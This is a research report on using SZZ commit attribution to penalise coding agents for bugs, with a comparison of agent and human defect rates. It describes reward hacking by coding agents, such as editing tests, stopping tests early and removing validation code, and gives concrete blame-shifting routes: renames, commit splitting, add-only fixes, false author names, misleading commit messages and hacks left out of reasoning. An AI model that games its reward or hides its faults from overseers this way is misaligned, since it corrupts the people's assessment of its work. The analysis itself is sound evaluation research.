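| Tangled fix that also rewrites C's lines, from an older and larger commit | A and C | A | C | Half each for A and C |
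| B renames or reformats A's faulty line before the fix | B | B | B | B |
| A and then B each add half of a fault on the same line | B | B | B | B |
| A and then B each add half of a fault on separate lines | A and B | B | Whoever made the larger commit | Half each for A and B |
| Fix that only adds lines | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

The rule makes a difference in only two rows. In the other three, git blame returns at most one candidate, and no rule can select a commit that git blame didn't return. In at least 35 of the 279 *SZZBench* scenarios, the candidates are missing one of the commits that Higo and colleagues count as correct. Better tracing can recover some missing commits, for example by ignoring whitespace if B only reindented the line.

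The patterns also affect the total penalty differently. When B renames the line, A's penalty moves to B and the total stays the same. When a fix only adds lines, no agent is penalized. If agents began to leave out more checks, a company that judged them by total penalties would see their work appear to improve.

### Accuracy and resistance to gaming

R-SZZ is among the most precise variants on real fixes. Its precision on *SZZBench* is 0.815, the highest of any configuration that traces whole lines, compared with 0.761 for B-SZZ. But a later edit to the faulty line still changes which commit it blames.

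R-SZZ can be easier to redirect than B-SZZ. Suppose agent A writes three lines, author B later renames a variable on one of them, and a fix then rewrites all three. B-SZZ returns both commits, so A is still blamed, and B is blamed wrongly. R-SZZ returns only B's commit, because it is the latest. Returning a single recent commit avoids a lot of false blame in ordinary histories, but here one later edit by someone else to any of the three lines is enough to clear A.

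An accuracy score is an average over the histories in the test data, and agents can change how common each kind of history is. For example, a hypothetical method X might find the right author for 90% of faulty lines that nobody has edited since, but for none of those that somebody else has edited, while method Y finds the right author for 70% of both.

| Share of faulty lines that somebody else edits before the fix | Accuracy of method X | Accuracy of method Y |
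|---|---|---|
| 5% | 85.5% | 70% |
| 22% | 70.2% | 70% |
| 50% | 45% | 70% |

A company that tested both methods on ordinary histories would choose X. If its agents' working habits then led to more of these edits, Y would become the better choice once their share passed about 22%. To measure resistance to gaming, researchers would have to commit the same bug in several ways and check whether the method assigns it to the same author each time. None of the developer-labelled data sets allows this check, because each bug in them has only one history.

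### The cost of editing old code

An honest agent can lose reward by cleaning up, because it takes over the blame for any faulty line it tidies.

In the model, old code raises f. Suppose a line has a hidden bug that somebody has a 30% chance of fixing later. An agent that renames something on that line adds 0.3 to its expected number of wrongful charges. At k = 5, this adds 1.5 to the expected penalty, more than four times the penalty for a typical change at the starting point. This gives the agent a useful incentive to look for bugs in a line before editing it, but it can avoid the penalty with less effort by leaving the line alone.

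This problem is worst in fragile files, because a file that has already needed many fixes probably contains more bugs. The reward therefore discourages maintenance where it is most needed. An agent might wrap an old function or write a second version of it when repairing the original would be better, which would leave the project with duplicate code and the old bug.

Meanwhile, the agent that wrote the bug benefits from the cleanup. If its code has confusing names or untidy formatting, other people are more likely to tidy it and take over the blame. Across many changes, the reward could favour agents that write untidy code over agents that clean it up.

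Some training methods would limit the harm. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning, has a model attempt the same task several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If the task requires an edit to a fragile line, every attempt runs the same risk of being wrongly blamed for a bug, and the comparison cancels that risk out. But if the cleanup is optional, attempts that skip it still score better. The comparison also requires a record of what happened to the code after each attempt, and a real project merges only one of them.

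### What agents have learned to exploit in coding tasks

Searches of the preprint server arXiv found no experiment in which researchers trained a coding agent on a defect-based reward and measured whether the agent shifted blame. *SZZBench* comes closest, but it tests attribution tools on fixed commit histories and involves no agent. Such rewards may not be in use yet. For resolving reported issues, the survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) describes rewards based on test results, similarity to a known fix, retrieval and learned preferences. It recommends test results as the main reward whenever tests are available.

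There is much more evidence on reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward without doing the intended task. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained the open model gpt-oss-20b on coding tasks that it could pass by cheating. In some, the model could edit the test cases that determined its reward. Training ran for 50 steps, with 40 tasks per step and eight attempts at each task.

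They then gave the model new tasks with tests that contradict the instructions, so no correct solution can pass. They told it in the prompt to stop and report such tests. On one set of programming problems, the model passed them by cheating in 3% of cases before training and 38% after.

Khursheed and colleagues ran a control experiment on two versions of gpt-oss-20b that they had first trained to follow written rules, including one against gaming evaluations. The experiment used ordinary bug-fixing tasks. They restored the original tests before grading, so editing the tests earned no reward.

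| Hack rate on the programming problems | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| After ordinary coding training | 0.5% | 6.4% |
| After training on tasks that reward cheating | 52% | 13% |

Ordinary training did not change version 1's hack rate but raised version 2's to 6.4%. On a separate set of tasks from real repositories, it lowered the hack rate of both versions. This control had only one training run per version, and version 1 became somewhat more likely to game simple written tasks (30%, up from 23%). Still, the results suggest that reinforcement learning on code does not by itself produce much cheating, and that it matters whether cheating is rewarded. An agent trained on a defect-based reward that uses SZZ would score higher by shifting blame.

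Prior knowledge of an exploit also seems to affect whether a model learns to use it. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four open models for 500 steps on competitive programming problems. The grader had three known weaknesses, one of which let a program stop the tests early and report success. In one version, the models had first read synthetic documents about the testing environment, and all four learned to hack even though the prompt did not mention hacking. In another version, the prompt described the weaknesses, and forbidding the models to use them delayed and reduced the hacking but did not stop it.

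*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) used a similar design and found less consistent results. When the prompt described the hacks and asked the models not to use them, all four models learned to hack in most runs. When the models knew about the hacks only from about 70,000 synthetic documents, both Olmo models learned to hack and neither GPT-OSS model did. One of the GPT-OSS models, gpt-oss-20b, had learned to cheat in Khursheed and colleagues' tasks, so the training tasks matter as well as the model.

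Other attempts have produced little hacking. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable grader and tried many forms of reinforcement learning, mainly on the 8B and 14B versions of Qwen 3. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for hacks. In one run, measured hacking rose about five times more slowly than the reward. Some of the rise in measured hacking came from honest but faulty programs that a weak grader had accepted.

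Yet Qwen3-8B did learn to hack in *Countdown-Code* (2026), where it first went through supervised fine-tuning on synthetic examples. Its hack rate on HumanEval, a coding benchmark outside the training tasks, rose from 3% after fine-tuning to 17% after reinforcement learning. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the rate rose from 4% before any of this training to 41% after both stages. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which was trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, hacked substantially more than the related V3 model on identical tasks.

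Agents have also found shortcuts that their developers did not intend. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Code Repair* (2025), longer training raised the share of successful pull requests to 65%, but the agent did this by removing validation code. SZZ would be poorly suited to catching this because a fix that restored the checks would only add lines.

Several of these shortcuts used version control. Before its developers added defences, *LEGO-RL* (2026) recorded agents reading the Git history in 4.6% to 20.5% of cases and editing test files in 2.4% to 19.4%. In *Maco-RL* (2026), a model working on a task from Django, a web framework, used a Git command to look up the real fix. These agents used the history to find answers rather than to change who gets blamed for a bug, but they show that agents will use Git in unintended ways when it helps them earn reward.

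### Would training lead an agent to shift blame?

Most of the hacks in these experiments are rewarded immediately. For example, a program that stops the tests early turns a failure into a pass within the same attempt. Blame-shifting, by contrast, only prevents a penalty that would come after somebody had found and fixed the bug. Most changes never lead to a penalty anyway, and a training run may well end before the relevant fixes exist.

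Noisy labels slow an agent's learning, but a training run can be large enough to make up for this. At the model's starting point, SZZ correctly blames the agent for 6.9% of its changes. If a habit halves this rate, the difference reaches two standard errors after about 330 changes with the habit and 330 without it. If wrongful blame also occurs, independently and at the rate estimated above, the number rises to about 1,100 of each. For comparison, Khursheed and colleagues' training run contained 16,000 attempts. The calculation is the same for an agent that halves its bugs, so noisy labels slow honest improvement as much as blame-shifting.

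Exploration is another obstacle, because reinforcement learning can only reinforce behaviour that the agent tries. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two training runs, outside coding, in which no hacking appeared. In one, the grader favoured a polite closing tone, and in the other, it favoured rigid formatting in answers to medical questions. The proposed explanation is that the model rarely produced either on its own, so training had little chance to reinforce them.

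That explanation is less reassuring about blame-shifting. Agents routinely rename variables, divide work into commits and leave out checks, so they would often try the relevant behaviour without looking for an exploit. Models can also pick up habits from examples. When Hu and colleagues showed other models three passing solutions to other tasks by an agent that had learned to hack, Claude Opus 4.7 produced hacks in 51.5% of its own submissions and GPT-5.5 in 0.8%. If coding agents copy commit habits as readily as some of these models copied hacks, an agent could pick up a habit from the repository without discovering it in training.

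A greater obstacle to blame-shifting is that the edit that shifts the blame is often in a different task from the one that benefits. Reinforcement learning usually assigns reward to one attempt at one task. Suppose an agent writes a bug in one task and renames a variable on the faulty line in a later one. SZZ blames the later commit, so the attempt with the rename gets the penalty. Training then discourages renaming and does nothing about the habit that caused the bug. The agent also gains nothing overall, because it made both commits.

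Training could reinforce leaving out a check more directly than any other pattern in the table, because the agent makes that choice in the same attempt that causes the bug and doesn't need anyone else to edit the line. This could also make the agent's code worse, since a missing check may raise p while it lowers q.

An agent that repairs its own bugs has more influence over its penalties, because it also chooses how to write the fix. If the company adds up penalties over all of the agent's work, fixes that SZZ cannot trace to the commit that introduced the bug lower the total. If the company scores each task separately, the reduction goes to the earlier task, so the training signal for how the agent writes fixes is weak.

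A company could also select for these habits without reinforcement learning. If it tested ten versions of an agent for several months and kept the one blamed for the fewest defects, it would favour any version whose bugs happened to be hard to trace. Repeating this for each new generation would strengthen the effect. The long delay would be less of a problem, since the company would have to wait for the results anyway.

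*The Verification Horizon* (2026) reports that removing obvious leaks from coding tasks was not enough, because improving agents may find shortcuts that people have difficulty anticipating. Its solution is a monitor that tracks the agent's actions during training and corrects the reward when success seems to depend on a shortcut. Blame-shifting would be harder to monitor, since a rename or a small commit looks the same whether or not it moves blame.

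### Habit and deliberate deception

None of the routes described so far requires an intention to deceive. An agent can learn to leave out checks because such changes earned more reward, without knowing that SZZ exists. To shift blame deliberately, it would need some idea of how the company assigns blame and would have to choose an edit for that reason.

Changing the rule and telling the agent about it could help distinguish a deliberate strategy from a habit. If the company announced that it would blame the largest candidate commit instead of the latest, an agent acting deliberately might immediately start making smaller commits. A habit would persist until further training changed it. The distinction also affects the remedy, because monitoring an agent's reasoning can reveal a plan only if there is one.

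Even then, the reasoning may not mention it. Hu and colleagues used a language model to judge the written reasoning that accompanied confirmed hacks. For the two Qwen models, about 30% of the reasoning left out the hack or presented it as legitimate. For Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, nearly all of it did, mostly by leaving the hack out. None of the models had been given a reason to hide anything. A model that leaves out a hack could be concealing it, but it could also have learned the behaviour without describing it.

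A pattern of misplaced blame is also weak evidence of intent. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) tested whether language-model agents in a chain of companies were worse at tracing a defect to their own company than to another. At first they seemed to be. With three companies in the chain, GPT agents were right 13.4% of the time when the defect came from their own company and 44.3% when it came from another. For Claude agents, the figures were 42.5% and 59.6%.

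The difference disappeared once the analysis controlled for how far the agent was from the point where the defect entered. Even in chains with only one company, where no agent could blame an outsider, accuracy one step from that point ranged from 5.4% to 97.7%, depending on where in the chain it was. A study of blame-shifting in code would need a similar control. If it found that an agent's bugs were often blamed on other people, it would have to compare them with bugs in equally old code that other people had edited equally often.

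## How does the attribution rule change comparisons between agents and human authors?

SZZ returns a commit, and someone still has to work out who wrote it, which can be difficult because agents often commit under a developer's name. In 2026, four research teams compared agents with humans as sources of bugs. Two found that agents' work led to bugs about as often as humans' work or less often, and two found that it needed more fixes.

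### From a commit to its author

Every Git commit names an author, whom Git defines as whoever wrote the code, and a committer, the person who put it into Git. The two differ when, for example, a maintainer applies somebody else's patch. By default, git blame shows the author, so a penalty based on SZZ would normally go to the named author.

According to Git's documentation, whoever makes a commit can use the --author option to record any name and email address as the author's. Git doesn't check whether that person had anything to do with the code. An agent that can run Git could therefore shift blame by committing its work under another name, without changing the code.

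The record can also be wrong without any such attempt. Suppose agent A writes total() on developer D's computer and commits it as c1 with D's Git settings. Git then records D as the author. SZZ blames the right commit, but a comparison of agents and humans counts the bug as human-written.

Some agents identify themselves in a trailer, a line at the end of the commit message such as "Co-authored-by: Claude". Git blame doesn't show trailers, so a tool has to read the message separately. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, found 850,157 commits by the agent Claude Code in a large archive of public repositories. Only 28,154 of them (3.3%) listed the agent's account as the author, and the team found the rest through the commit messages. A trailer also applies to the whole commit, so it can't show whether the agent or the developer wrote the faulty line.

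Squash merges lose more detail because they combine all the commits in a pull request into one. If agent A wrote total() and developer D wrote a second function in the same pull request, git blame afterwards gives both functions the same author. Until December 2019, that author was whoever had opened the pull request, according to GitHub's *Improved attribution when squashing commits* (2019). GitHub now credits the other authors as co-authors, but doesn't record which lines each person or agent wrote. GitHub's *Git commit author shown when squash merging a pull request* (2022) explains that people who merge their own pull requests can also choose which of their email addresses to record. A tool that identifies authors by email could therefore mistake one person for two. Projects on GitHub can require squash merging for every pull request.

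Because of these gaps, researchers find different agents depending on where they look. Khosravani and Mockus compared the commits they studied with AIDev, a public collection of agents' pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025.

| Agent | Pull requests in AIDev | Commits found by Khosravani and Mockus |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 814,522 | 843 |
| GitHub Copilot | 50,447 | 1,127,201 |
| Cursor | 32,941 | 0 |
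| Devin | 29,744 | 215,998 |
| Claude Code | 5,137 | 850,157 |

Codex is nearly absent from the commits, probably mainly because its work rarely carried its name even before it was merged. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) examined the commits inside the pull requests and found that fewer than 2% of those from Codex carried any marker. The rest were under the developer's login. Khosravani and Mockus instead attribute the absence to squash merges.

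Pull request labels can identify Codex's work, but they apply to the whole pull request, including any commits by a developer. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) checked 325 merged pull requests that AIDev attributes to agents. The agent made all the substantive code changes in 67.1% of them, a human made some in 21.8%, and a human made all of them in 6.2%. The rest were unclear. Counting human code as agent code, or unmarked agent code as human code, makes the two groups more alike and tends to hide real differences between them.

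### Rewritten history

Developers can also change the commit history after making a commit. Amending replaces a commit with a corrected version, and rebasing can combine, split or move a series of commits. Both give new identifiers to the changed commit and to every later commit built on it.

Rapaport, Pautet and colleagues (2025), in *Altered Histories in Version Control System Repositories*, looked for such changes in 111 million public Git repositories using Software Heritage, an archive that repeatedly copies repositories and keeps the old copies. In 1.22 million repositories (1.1%), a later copy lacked a commit that an earlier one had contained. This is a minimum, because the archive misses any commit that appears and disappears between two visits.

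The team traced the rewrites to 8.7 million directly altered commits. In 1.16 million of these, only the commit's metadata had changed, including the author's name or email address in 667,424 of them. Many of those edits may be harmless, such as a corrected address. In another 763,369 cases, the same content was split across several commits, which can lower an author's share of blamed commits without changing the code.

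Pull request branches, which developers often tidy before merging, accounted for 38% of the rewrites, and main branches accounted for 11%. Rewriting a main branch can change which author SZZ finds, and a company that had stored the identifier of a blamed commit might no longer find that commit in the repository. Rewriting is also more common in the popular projects that researchers tend to study. Rapaport and colleagues found it in about 3% of GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars (users' bookmarks), compared with 0.3% of those with one star or none.

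### Four comparisons of agents and humans

Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) used SZZ itself in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* to compare samples of 2,275 merged agent pull requests and 2,275 merged human ones from the same Python projects and periods. They treated a commit as a bug fix if its message contained a word such as "fix", "bug" or "crash", ran PyDriller's version of SZZ, and counted the pull requests that contained a blamed commit. They divided the time agents had been active in each project into four equal periods. The share of blamed pull requests was lower for agents in all four, but the difference was significant only in the last (p = 0.021). Even that result is weak, because a standard correction for running four tests would require a p-value below 0.0125.

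Khosravani and Mockus used a simpler rule. For each bug fix by a human, they blamed the last commit to change the same file before the fix. They then divided each agent's share of blamed commits by its share of all commits in the project, so a ratio of 1 means the shares are equal. The ratios were 0.33 for Claude Code, 0.38 for OpenHands and 0.56 for Aider.

In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) took every line that agents and humans added to 182 repositories between May 2025 and May 2026 and searched forward for the first commit that changed or removed it. They classed commits that fixed bugs or security problems, or reverted earlier work, as corrective maintenance. Agents' lines received corrective maintenance at 1.46 times the human rate (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 2.08). Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of humans'.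 When Xia and Miller counted changes of every kind, they found no clear difference (rate ratio 1.11, interval 0.85 to 1.45).

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked for pull requests that fixed something in the same files within 30 days of a merge, rather than tracing lines. They then used a language model to confirm whether each one fixed the specific change made by the earlier pull request. A researcher checked 60 of the confirmed fixes and found that 54 had been classified correctly. Confirmed fixes followed 3.68% of 2,012 agent pull requests and 2.34% of 4,063 human ones. Within the same repositories, the odds of a confirmed fix were 1.62 times as high for agents (interval 1.10 to 2.39).

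| Study | How the researchers recognised agents | What counted against the author | Result for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazloomzadeh and colleagues | Pull request's branch, account or description | SZZ blames a commit in the pull request | Slightly lower, mostly not significant |
| Khosravani and Mockus | Commit's author or message | The commit is the last to change a file before a human fixes a bug there | 0.33 to 0.56 of the expected share |
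| Xia and Miller | Commit's author or message | A corrective commit changes the line | 1.46 times the human rate |
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Pull request labels from AIDev | A later pull request fixes the change | 1.62 times the human odds |

### Who writes the fix?

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also recorded who opened each confirmed fix. Of the 263 fixes to agents' pull requests, the same agent opened 69.6%, a human opened 27.4%, and another agent or bot opened 3.0%. The same-agent share was 59% for Codex and 95% for Copilot. Humans opened 89.1% of the 110 fixes to human pull requests.

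"The same agent" here means the same product. Two pull requests from Copilot could involve different model versions and developers, and a person may have found the bug and told the agent how to fix it. People contributed to some of the fixes. Excluding Codex, whose commits carry too few markers to classify, agents wrote every commit in 76.4% of the fixes they opened.

Xia and Miller found a similar pattern with a different method. Agents made close to half of the bug-fix changes to agents' lines, although humans had made about 11 times as many commits in the average repository.

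SZZ traces a bug back from the commit that fixed it, and an agent often writes the fixes for its own bugs, so it can influence whether it is blamed. It can avoid blame with a fix that only adds lines, because SZZ traces the lines that a fix deletes or changes. It can also avoid blame by writing "handle short lists" instead of "fix crash" in the commit message, because the keyword search used by Mazloomzadeh and colleagues then doesn't recognise the commit as a fix. The agent would have less influence if someone else fixed the bug.

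Who writes the fixes also affects the result from Khosravani and Mockus, because they counted only fixes by humans. Suppose agents write 20% of a project's commits, and their commits introduce bugs as often as humans' do. Suppose also that humans fix 27.4% of the agents' bugs and 89.1% of the humans' bugs, as in the data from Takerngsaksiri and colleagues. Agents then cause about 7% of the bugs that humans fix. Dividing that by their 20% share of commits gives a ratio of 0.36, close to the ratios for Claude Code and OpenHands, even though agents and humans introduce bugs at the same rate. If the agents' commits introduced bugs 1.62 times as often as humans', the ratio would be 0.55, about the same as Aider's.

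This calculation can't correct the published ratios, because the shares come from a different mix of agents and from pull requests instead of commits. But it shows that leaving out agents' own fixes could by itself produce ratios this low.

Khosravani and Mockus call these ratios their weakest evidence on code quality, for another reason. Between 15% and 46% of the later commits were missing from their archive, so the last recorded commit before a fix was often not the actual last one. They checked their rule against line-level SZZ on 357 pairs of a fix and a file, and the two methods agreed on whether the author was an agent or a human in 99% of them. However, line-level SZZ attributed only 1.1% of the pairs (about four) to an agent, so labeling every author human would have agreed with it just as often.

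### How much does the attribution rule explain?

The attribution rule could explain the low ratios in the census by Khosravani and Mockus. It is a poorer explanation for the disagreement between Mazloomzadeh and colleagues and Xia and Miller, whose rules are nearly the same. SZZ traces a line back from the fix, while Xia and Miller trace it forward to the fix. Both attribute the bug to the last author to change the line before the fix, so they make the same errors with add-only fixes, tangled fixes and later edits to a faulty line.

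The two teams counted differently. If a fix rewrites 500 lines from one pull request, Mazloomzadeh and colleagues count one blamed pull request, while Xia and Miller count 500 changed lines. A few large fixes can therefore have much more influence on Xia and Miller's result.

SZZ's errors could also hide a real difference. Suppose 6% of agents' pull requests and 4% of humans' introduce a bug. With PyDriller's precision of 0.39 and recall of 0.67, and false blame spread evenly, SZZ would blame about 9.3% of the agents' pull requests and 7.9% of the humans'. The ratio would shrink from 1.5 to about 1.17, which would usually not be significant in a sample of this size. So the result from Mazloomzadeh and colleagues doesn't rule out a moderately higher bug rate for agents. Evenly spread errors would not make agents look better than humans, though, unless chance played a part or other errors fell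 more heavily on humans.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues provide a more direct test because they applied two rules to the same pull requests. Under the looser rule, which counted any later fix to the same files, the odds of a fix were 1.41 times as high for agents as for humans. Under the stricter rule, which required the later pull request to fix the specific change, they were 1.62 times as high. The confidence intervals overlap, so the choice of rule may not affect this comparison. It does greatly affect how many pull requests are counted. In the full agent sample, 1,032 had a possible fix under the looser rule, but only 203 had a confirmed fix under the stricter one. An individual agent's penalty could therefore depend heavily on the rule even when the comparison with humans does not.

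### Different agents, dates and tasks

Like Xia and Miller, Rahman and colleagues followed lines forward from the merge, but they got a different result. They tracked 648,959 lines from 2,794 pull requests in 215 repositories until the end of 2025. Later commits changed agents' lines at 0.83 times the rate for humans' lines (interval 0.75 to 0.93). Bug fixes made up 35.6% of the commits that changed agents' code and 32.5% of those that changed humans' code, which was not a clear difference.

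The mix of agents may explain part of this. Rahman and colleagues identified agent code by pull request labels, and nearly all of it came from Copilot, Codex and Devin. Xia and Miller relied on names and markers in commits. If Codex commits were as rarely marked in their data as in AIDev, this method would miss most of them and count them as human. In Rahman and colleagues' data, code from Codex changed at 0.69 times the human rate and code from Claude Code at 1.66 times. But the Claude Code figure comes from only 31 pull requests, and its interval runs from 0.81 to 3.41. A larger sample might show that agents differ more from each other than from humans.

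The result also depends on how the data are weighted. Rahman and colleagues gave each pull request equal weight because one pull request contributed 41.6% of Devin's lines. When they gave each line equal weight instead, the rate for agents was 0.91 times the human rate, with an interval from 0.69 to 1.20. That result is compatible with the small overall difference that Xia and Miller found.

The period studied can change the result even for one agent. Over the whole period, later commits changed Devin's lines at 0.95 times the human rate, but for pull requests merged from 16 May 2025, the rate was 0.61 times the human rate. The comparison by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues ends in June 2025, while Xia and Miller's data run from May 2025 to May 2026, so the two studies cover different generations of agents.

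People have also had longer to find bugs in older code. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that the share of agent pull requests with a blamed commit fell between the second and third periods, and suggested that agents or the people reviewing their work had improved. But they stopped collecting data in November 2025, so people had less time to find and fix bugs in the later pull requests. This has less effect on their comparison of agents with humans, because they sampled both groups from the same periods.

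The four teams may also have compared different kinds of work. In the projects that Mazloomzadeh and colleagues studied, agents worked mostly on documentation, dependencies and tests, and the team didn't match agent and human pull requests by task. A documentation change is unlikely to introduce a bug, so this mix of tasks could have lowered the agents' rate.

Even for a single agent, the mix of tasks differs between pull requests and direct commits. When Khosravani and Mockus classified Devin's work, new features made up 45% of its pull requests but 21% of its direct commits, while bug fixes made up 27% of pull requests and 46% of direct commits. The type of task doesn't fully explain the difference between agents and humans, however, because agents' lines still changed at 0.87 times the human rate when Rahman and colleagues compared the two within the same repository and type of task.

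Projects also differ in how they review code. Xia and Miller found that for each 10-percentage-point rise in the share of pull requests merged without review, the rate at which agents' lines were changed, relative to humans', was roughly 6% higher. Some of the extra fixes could therefore result from weak review, which lets through bugs that another project would have caught before merging.

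## Do language-model investigators and regression tests attribute bugs more reliably?

Language-model agents find the bug-introducing commit more often than SZZ does. On 79 Java fixes for which developers had identified that commit, the agent Claude Code had an F1 of 0.771, compared with 0.500 for the best rule-based variant of SZZ. A regression test, which checks whether a known bug is present, can give stronger evidence than either because its result depends on the program's behavior rather than on who edited which line. But many bugs have no test that runs on old versions of the code.

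Developers can influence both methods. A language-model agent reads commit messages, which the developer under investigation may have written, and the commit that a regression test identifies can depend on who wrote the test.

### Searching instead of tracing

SZZ looks up who last changed the lines that a fix deleted. An agent-based method gives a language model the fix and has it search the history, read commits and pick the one that caused the bug. If author B renamed the parameter n in total(), git blame stops at B's commit. An agent can read that commit, find that the loop already read one price too many before the rename, and continue back to c1.

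*LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* (Risse and Böhme, 2026) presents two methods. One of them, SZZ-Agent, first runs ordinary SZZ. An agent then reads the candidate commits and picks the earliest one that introduced the bug, or none. If it picks none, or SZZ found no candidates, a second stage collects the history of every file the fix changed and runs a binary search over it. At each step, the agent reads the files as they stood at one commit and judges whether the bug was already there. Once about 30 commits remain, the agent chooses among them directly.

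Risse and Böhme varied these settings and found that the binary search was unnecessary. In their second method, Simple-SZZ-Agent, the agent receives the history of all the changed files at once and picks the commit that introduced the bug. On 200 Linux fixes, this method had an F1 of 0.81, compared with 0.77 for SZZ-Agent and 0.54 for the original SZZ.

The agent searches the history for short pieces of text from the fix, with a median length of 21 characters, instead of reading every commit. One kernel fix only added a check for a missing value, so SZZ had no line to trace. The agent searched for a function name from the fix's commit message and found the commit that had introduced the function.

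Simple-SZZ-Agent can't find a culprit that shares no file with the fix, and 5.5% to 13.2% of fixes had such a culprit, depending on the dataset. AgentSZZ, from Lyu and colleagues, can search the whole repository. It starts with git blame, then looks up names or follows a function's history if blame doesn't help. It found 37% of the culprits outside the history of the fixed files and 64% of the culprits for fixes that only added lines. LLM4SZZ, which also uses a language model but relies more on git blame, found 14% and 41%, respectively.

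Lyu and colleagues examined 50 of AgentSZZ's errors. In 24, it named a plausible commit near the right one, and in 11 it stopped at a later, related commit. It reported high confidence in 40 of the 50, so discarding its low-confidence answers would remove few of the wrong ones.

Accuracy also varies with the kind of bug. *MAS-SZZ*, by Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), uses an agent to trace the origin of security flaws. The agent goes back through the history and judges at each commit whether the flaw was present. With the best of eight models, the method had an F1 of 0.74 on flaws in C and C++ programs but only 0.38 on one of two Java datasets.

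People and agents can disagree about whether a bug was present in old code. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) used an agent to select 2,457 bugs that already existed on 1 January 2025 and that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. They checked 100 of these by hand and rejected 12, some for being newer than that date or not being bugs. A second agent check rejected 17 of the same 100, but the hand check had rejected only six of those 17.

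### An agent with no search instructions

AgentSZZ and SZZ-Agent both specify how the agent begins. *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies* (Kondo, Kondo and colleagues, 2026) instead gave Claude Code a repository and a bug fix, asked which commits had introduced the bug, and let it choose the method. The study ran Claude Code three times on each of 79 Java fixes from 70 projects in the GitHub data of Rosa and colleagues.

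Developers had identified the commit that introduced the bug in the message of each of these fixes, so Kondo and colleagues removed its identifier. They also removed other clues, such as that commit's author or date, from 32 messages. They then deleted all later commits from the repository and blocked internet access. Claude Code's training data could still have included some of the bugs.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
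|---|---|---|---|
| B-SZZ | 0.280 | 0.658 | 0.392 |
| R-SZZ | 0.536 | 0.468 | 0.500 |
| LLM4SZZ | 0.622 | 0.591 | 0.606 |
| SZZ-Agent | 0.655 | 0.616 | 0.635 |
| AgentSZZ | 0.735 | 0.641 | 0.685 |
| Simple-SZZ-Agent | 0.696 | 0.696 | 0.696 |
| Claude Code | 0.767 | 0.776 | 0.771 |

The last five methods all used Claude Sonnet 5, so a better model doesn't explain Claude Code's lead. An investigation took 50 seconds and cost 17 cents on average.

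Claude Code rarely traced lines with git blame, which made up only 24 of its 1,808 Git commands (1.3%). Another 94% were git log, which lists commits, or git show, which displays one. In 54% of runs, it began by listing commits with only the first line of each message. In about 80%, it looked through the history before opening individual commits.

This freedom may help only capable models. When Lyu and colleagues gave the smaller GPT-5-mini general-purpose commands, its F1 was below 0.28 on all four of their datasets. It also ran in a different agent program with a different time limit, so the model may not be the only reason for the low scores.

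An agent's investigation is also less repeatable than SZZ. In 11 of the 79 cases, Claude Code's three runs did not all return the same commits, so a penalty could depend on which run the company used. In another 11, all three runs gave the same answer, which differed from the developer's, so a majority vote would not have changed it.

### The 22 disputed cases

Kondo and colleagues then read the code and history behind all 22 fixes for which at least one run disagreed with the developer's label.

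| Reason for the disagreement | Cases |
|---|---|
| Claude Code was wrong | 6 |
| The developer's label was wrong | 7 |
| One commit contained a latent bug and a later one triggered it | 4 |
| People could disagree about whether the problem was a bug | 2 |
| The same change existed as separate commits on two branches | 2 |
| The fix repaired two bugs and the label covered only one | 1 |

In one wrong label, for a fix to an Android app, the developer had named a commit that changed only the iOS version. The commit just before it had caused the bug. In one of its own errors, Claude Code blamed an incomplete fix instead of the commit that had removed a necessary setting. SZZ makes the same mistake when a fix comes in stages.

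The team corrected four of the wrong labels. They dropped the other three, which they couldn't settle, and the nine ambiguous cases. On the remaining 67 cases, Claude Code's saved answers had an F1 of 0.938, and Simple-SZZ-Agent was next with 0.826.

Most of that rise comes from dropping cases. The published counts imply that Claude Code's recall on the 67 cases would have been about 0.89 even with the original labels, up from 0.776 on all 79. The four corrections raised it to 0.940. The score therefore describes bugs that have one clear bug-introducing commit. A company that assigns penalties would still have to handle the dropped cases and decide whom to penalize for a latent bug.

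The audit was also one-sided. When Claude Code agreed with the developer, the team checked that the named commit fitted the fix but did not look for other commits that might have caused the bug. Any mistake Claude Code and the developer shared would still count as correct, which could make the audited score too high. The original 0.771 is too low, because it penalises Claude Code for disagreeing with wrong labels.

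### Messages from the author under investigation

If agent A had committed total() with the message "Update documentation", an investigator that chooses which commits to open by reading their messages might skip c1. Git blame doesn't use commit messages, so SZZ would still trace the faulty loop to agent A.

Kondo and colleagues tested how much Claude Code relies on commit messages by deleting all of them, including the fix's own. Its F1 fell from 0.771 to 0.751. The difference was not significant, but a sample of 79 fixes could easily miss a small effect. Without the messages, Claude Code made 33% more tool calls, took 26% longer and cost 20% more.

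Risse and Böhme found a larger effect on 100 recent Linux fixes. When they withheld only the fix's commit message, the F1 of SZZ-Agent fell from 0.81 to 0.73. With the message but not the diff, F1 was 0.77. They used a different model and tool, so we can't tell from the two experiments which messages matter most.

A false message can also give an agent a reason not to read the code, which it would have to do if the message were missing. Two searches found no experiment that gave an attribution agent false messages. The closest example comes from work on bug repair by Jiang and colleagues, in which a message wrongly described deleted code as "redundant" and an agent that had found the right repair never made it.

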